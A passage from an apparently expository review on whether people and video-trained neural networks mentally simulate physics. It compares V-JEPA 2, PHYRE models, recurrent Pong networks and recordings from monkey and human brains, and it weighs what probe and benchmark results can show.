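Li and colleagues repeated the test on *Physion++*, where the outcome depends on hidden properties such as mass and friction. V-JEPA 2's predictions were right 70.4% of the time but differed from the human majority's on 50.1% of the scenes. If the errors were independent, the human majority was right only about half the time. The test differed from the main one in several ways, so it is better evidence that the disagreement extends beyond one set of videos than of its exact size.

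The study shows that the answers these probes read out from these networks follow a different pattern from people's answers. It is much weaker evidence that people simulate the future while the networks do not. The researchers accept that an encoder may contain something like a simulation that their probes failed to use.

### Why matching errors would not be enough

Suppose a researcher runs the noisy simulator from the 2013 tower experiments a thousand times on each of 100,000 towers and records the average share of blocks that fall. The researcher then trains an image network to predict that number from a picture of the tower. If training succeeds, the network reproduces the simulator's graded answers, including its tendency to overestimate how many blocks will fall from stable towers. But the network computes each answer in a single pass, without simulating the blocks' motion. On towers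 like those in training, comparing average answers could not distinguish the network from the simulator.

Other tests might distinguish the copy from the simulator. The copy may fail on towers of a height absent from its training, although the simulator works for any height. Longer events also take the simulator more steps to predict, while the copy does the same amount of work every time. But a copy trained on more heights would pass the first test, and training on enough examples could remove many other differences in behaviour.

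A network that makes different errors from people may still simulate much as they do, but misjudge different things about the scene. The noisy and noiseless versions of the 2013 simulator, for example, use the same engine and rules, but the noisy one fitted people's judgements much better.

A small study shows how strongly comparisons with people depend on which simulator represents the simulation theory. In *Contrasting RNN-based and simulation-based models of human physical parameter inference* (2020), Otero Mediero and Bramley trained a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next, on a task in which people infer hidden physical properties from motion. They trained it extensively to imitate a lifetime of experience. Its answers and errors matched people's much better than did those of an ideal observer, a model that draws the best possible conclusions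 from simulations.

This is good evidence against ideal simulation as an account of people's errors, but weaker evidence against simulation in general, because an ideal observer lacks the imperfections that made the tower model fit. A noisy simulator with a limited number of runs would have been a stronger rival. The work appeared as a conference poster, and its result is a reason to run that comparison.

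Success on new problems does not require a rollout either. Shiqian Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the Learning Mechanisms in Physical Reasoning*, using a set of two-dimensional puzzles called PHYRE. The player adds a red ball to a scene so that, for example, a green object ends up touching a blue one. They compared RPIN, which predicts ten steps of motion before judging whether the ball will work, with an image classifier that judges from the starting picture alone. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when a model solves puzzles in fewer attempts.

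| | New puzzles of familiar types | New types of puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| RPIN (predicts motion) | 85.5 | 50.9 |
| Image classifier | 84.2 | 56.3 |
| Video classifier given eight true frames | 96.6 | 94.2 |

The classifier did about as well as RPIN on familiar types of puzzle and better on new ones, even though RPIN had extra information about the objects. Treating success on new puzzles as a sign of mental simulation would therefore wrongly suggest that the classifier, rather than RPIN, was the network that simulates.

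The last row shows that accurate motion information helps. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the true frames with frames from a learned video predictor, and they attribute this to errors that build up over the rollout. But the true frames may exaggerate the benefit. They are a second apart, so eight of them can show the puzzle being solved, in which case the classifier only has to recognise success. The study didn't include human players, so it is evidence about what the task requires, not about how people do it.

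### Changing what a network has to track

Evidence about representations is stronger when researchers build networks that differ in what they represent and check which ones make the same errors as people. Rajalingham, Piccato and Jazayeri (2022), in *Recurrent neural networks with explicit representation of dynamic latent variables*, did this with a version of Pong. A ball crosses the screen, sometimes bouncing off the top or bottom, and disappears behind a barrier for roughly the last 0.9 seconds. The player moves a paddle up or down to meet it.

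A player could plausibly solve the task either by mentally tracking the hidden ball moment by moment or by working out the endpoint directly from the ball's initial position and velocity. Both methods can give the right answer, so accuracy doesn't show which one the player used.

Twelve people and two monkeys played the same 200 trajectories. For each one, the researchers measured how far the paddle ended up above or below the ball. People's error patterns were very similar to one another (a correlation of 0.95, after correction for noise), and the monkeys' were nearly as similar to people's (0.89).

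The researchers then trained several hundred recurrent networks to place the paddle. They trained some only on that task and others also to output the ball's position, either while it was visible or throughout its flight. They did not train any of the networks on people's or monkeys' answers.

Networks that tracked the hidden ball tended to make errors that were more humanlike, even though nobody had trained them to make such errors. How well a simple probe could read the ball's position from a network's activity explained 36% of the variation in how humanlike its errors were, while the network's accuracy explained about 1%.

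Training a network to track something might make its errors more humanlike only because it makes the network's activity smoother. The researchers tested this by training other networks to have slow, smooth activity without any tracking goal. These networks made errors that were more humanlike than those of the networks trained only to place the paddle, but less humanlike than those of the tracking networks.

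This design gives better evidence than the feature analysis of the *Physion* scenes, because the researchers changed what the networks had to represent instead of only measuring it afterwards. The results support the idea that people follow the hidden ball, but they don't show that people represent it in the same form as the networks. About two-thirds of the variation between networks also remains unexplained. The game has only one ball, so it can't show whether people would follow nine balls.

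### What probes find inside a video network

Large video networks aren't told to track any particular quantity as they learn, so researchers have to search their activity for one. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examines whether these networks contain anything like the state of a physics engine, with separate quantities that can be used for many tasks. The researchers trained probes on every layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and on a large VideoMAE-v2.

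They used IntPhys videos of matched possible and impossible events, and videos of a single simulated ball whose speed, direction and acceleration were known.

Probes could barely distinguish possible from impossible events in the first third of V-JEPA 2's layers. Their accuracy rose sharply to between 85% and 95% about one-third of the way through the network, then fell towards the output. The ball's direction became readable at the same depth, but its speed and the size of its acceleration were readable from the earliest layers.

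If the network worked like a physics engine, it might use direction of motion to decide whether an event is possible. Joseph and colleagues therefore compared the part of the network's activity that carries information about direction with the part that carries information about possibility. The angle between the two averaged 69 degrees, where 90 would mean no overlap, and the small overlap was no greater than between parts chosen at random. The researchers conclude that the network represents physics separately for each task, instead of in one reusable state.

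This conclusion depends on what the IntPhys probes detected. A probe that detected the splicing artefact in the original videos would probably share little activity with a probe for direction. Repeating the comparison on the repaired videos would show whether this explains the lack of overlap. The findings about speed and direction come from the ball videos, so this problem doesn't affect them.

The network's attention heads let each patch of the video draw on information from other patches. At one-third of the network's depth, some heads attend mainly to patches close together in space and time. Joseph and colleagues also suppressed this local attention in several ways and retested the probes. The figures for direction are the share of variation that a probe could explain.

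| Local attention suppressed | Direction | Possible or impossible | Recognising photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| In space | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| In time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| In space and time, closer range | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Both physical abilities suffered much more than photograph recognition, which is good evidence that the network needs local attention to process motion. The researchers describe this as a shared mechanism, but the results in the table suggest that it is only partly shared. Suppression in time reduced performance on the possible-or-impossible test almost to guessing but left most of the information about direction. The last kind of suppression removed most of the information about direction but did less harm to performance on the possible-or-impossible test.

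They also tried to change the direction that the network represents. Moving the activity along one probe's axis left the decoded direction more than 80 degrees from the target, not much better than the 90 degrees expected from a random direction. Moving it along all of the several dozen axes they had found brought the error below half a degree. The network therefore spreads its representation of direction across many dimensions.

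But they measured the direction read out by a probe, not a prediction of where the ball would go. To show that V-JEPA 2 uses this information, researchers would have to rotate the represented direction and find that the ball's predicted motion changes to match. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) continues this line of work by altering VideoMAE's internal activity while the network runs.

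Even with a complete account of this kind, comparing the network with people would require care. Joseph and colleagues argue that a distributed code counts against a physics engine and in favour of the view that physical judgement relies on rules of thumb. But they also note that neurons in the primate visual cortex represent direction in a similar way. Each neuron responds most to one direction, and together the neurons cover all directions. If brains spread direction over many neurons, a distributed code doesn't make a network less like a person. It is also compatible with a physics engine, since a simulator can store a velocity in one number or in a thousand, as long as it updates the velocity correctly at each step.

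### Comparing networks with recordings from brains

Recordings from neurons let researchers compare activity inside the brain with activity inside a network. In *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, Rajalingham, Sohn and Jazayeri (2025) recorded 1,889 neurons from two monkeys playing the Pong task, in a frontal area involved in timing and planning movements.

A single fixed formula could estimate the ball's position from the neurons' combined activity, whether the ball was visible or hidden. The estimates correlated with the true position at 0.97 horizontally and 0.83 vertically. The vertical figure is more informative because horizontal position mostly reflects how much time has passed. Monkeys tend to follow the ball with their eyes and hands, so the neural activity might have reflected only that tracking, but the correlation was still above 0.6 after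 the researchers accounted for these movements.

They then compared the neurons with the recurrent networks from the earlier study. For every pair of moments in the task, they measured how much the neurons' activity differed and how much each network's activity differed, then checked how closely the two sets of differences matched. The more precisely a network represented the hidden ball, the better it matched the neurons, and this precision explained about half the variation in the match. On average, the networks trained to track the hidden ball played less accurately than the others, and their accuracy was further from the monkeys', so the better match didn't come from better play.

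About a quarter of a second after the ball began to move, the neurons' activity already indicated where it would end up. None of the networks showed this early signal, and errors in it correlated with errors in the monkeys' play. The monkeys may combine a quick guess with moment-by-moment tracking, in which case a network could match their tracking without making the early guess.

In *Neural Foundations of Mental Simulation*, Nayebi, Rajalingham and colleagues (2023) used the same recordings to test 41 models that take video as input, and also compared the models with people on *Physion*. Most of these models had an encoder trained on images or video and a predictor that forecasts how the encoder's output will change. None had trained on Pong. For each model, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts every neuron's activity from the model's activity, then tested it on held-out trajectories.

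| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the neurons |
|---|---|
| Networks that predict pixels | 0.14–0.25 |
| Networks with a separate slot for each object | 0.14–0.23 |
| Predictors added to image encoders | up to 0.30 |
| Video-trained encoders VC-1 and R3M alone | 0.19 and 0.25 |
| VC-1 and R3M with predictors added | 0.46–0.49 |
| True position of the hidden ball | 0.51 |
| True position and velocity | 0.61 |

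VC-1 and R3M learned from video filmed from a person's own viewpoint, much of it showing hands at work. Adding a predictor roughly doubled their match with the neurons, which is good evidence that the neurons' activity depends on predicting the ball and not only on recognising the scene. A third encoder, VIP, had the same design as R3M and similar training video but a different training goal, and it matched the neurons poorly, so training on such video was not enough by itself.

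The last two rows limit what the match can show. The ball's true position, just two numbers at each moment, predicted the neurons' activity better than any network did. A good score may therefore mean only that a network tracks the ball, which two systems can both do while updating the position in quite different ways.

The study also shows why one benchmark isn't enough. The pixel predictors came closest to people on *Physion*, in both accuracy and pattern of answers, but were among the worst at matching the neurons. One of them, FitVid, predicted that the Pong ball would stay where it was. Across all the models, accuracy on *Physion* was not reliably related to how well the hidden ball's position could be read from their activity (a correlation of −0.24). Only the models built on VC-1 did reasonably well on both comparisons, and even they fell short of the noise ceilings. Nayebi and colleagues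 left out graph networks and the intuitive physics engine because neither works from raw video, so the results don't show how those compare with the models tested.

Recordings from people are much rarer. In *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Bougou, Pramod and colleagues (2026) reported recordings from two paralysed men with electrodes in the superior parietal lobule, an area near the top of the brain that helps to guide movement. Activity there was stronger when the men judged which way a tower of blocks would fall than when they judged which colour of block was more common in the same tower. It was also stronger for videos of physical events than for videos of social ones.

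One of the men then watched an object roll or fly towards another object and either hit or miss it. The researchers trained a decoder to distinguish hits from misses in one kind of scene and tested it on the other. It succeeded from about 400 milliseconds before contact, but only with the neurons that had responded more strongly to physics in both earlier tasks. With the neurons that had responded more strongly to the control tasks, the decoder could distinguish hits from misses in the kind of scene it was trained on, but not in the other.

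This is the kind of generalisation that a reusable model of physics should produce, and it was found in a human brain. But the results for individual neurons come from one man, and the recordings can't show that these neurons cause his predictions. An object's path 400 milliseconds before contact may also already reveal where it is going. Bougou and colleagues leave open whether the neurons compute the prediction through step-by-step updates.

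Researchers could run the same test on a network. They could show V-JEPA 2 the same clips, stopped 400 milliseconds before contact, then train a probe on rolling objects and test it on thrown ones. If the probe succeeded, it would show that the network, like this man's brain, carries a signal for an upcoming collision that is common to both kinds of scene. They could then change that signal and see whether the network predicts a miss, which would test whether the signal affects its predictions.
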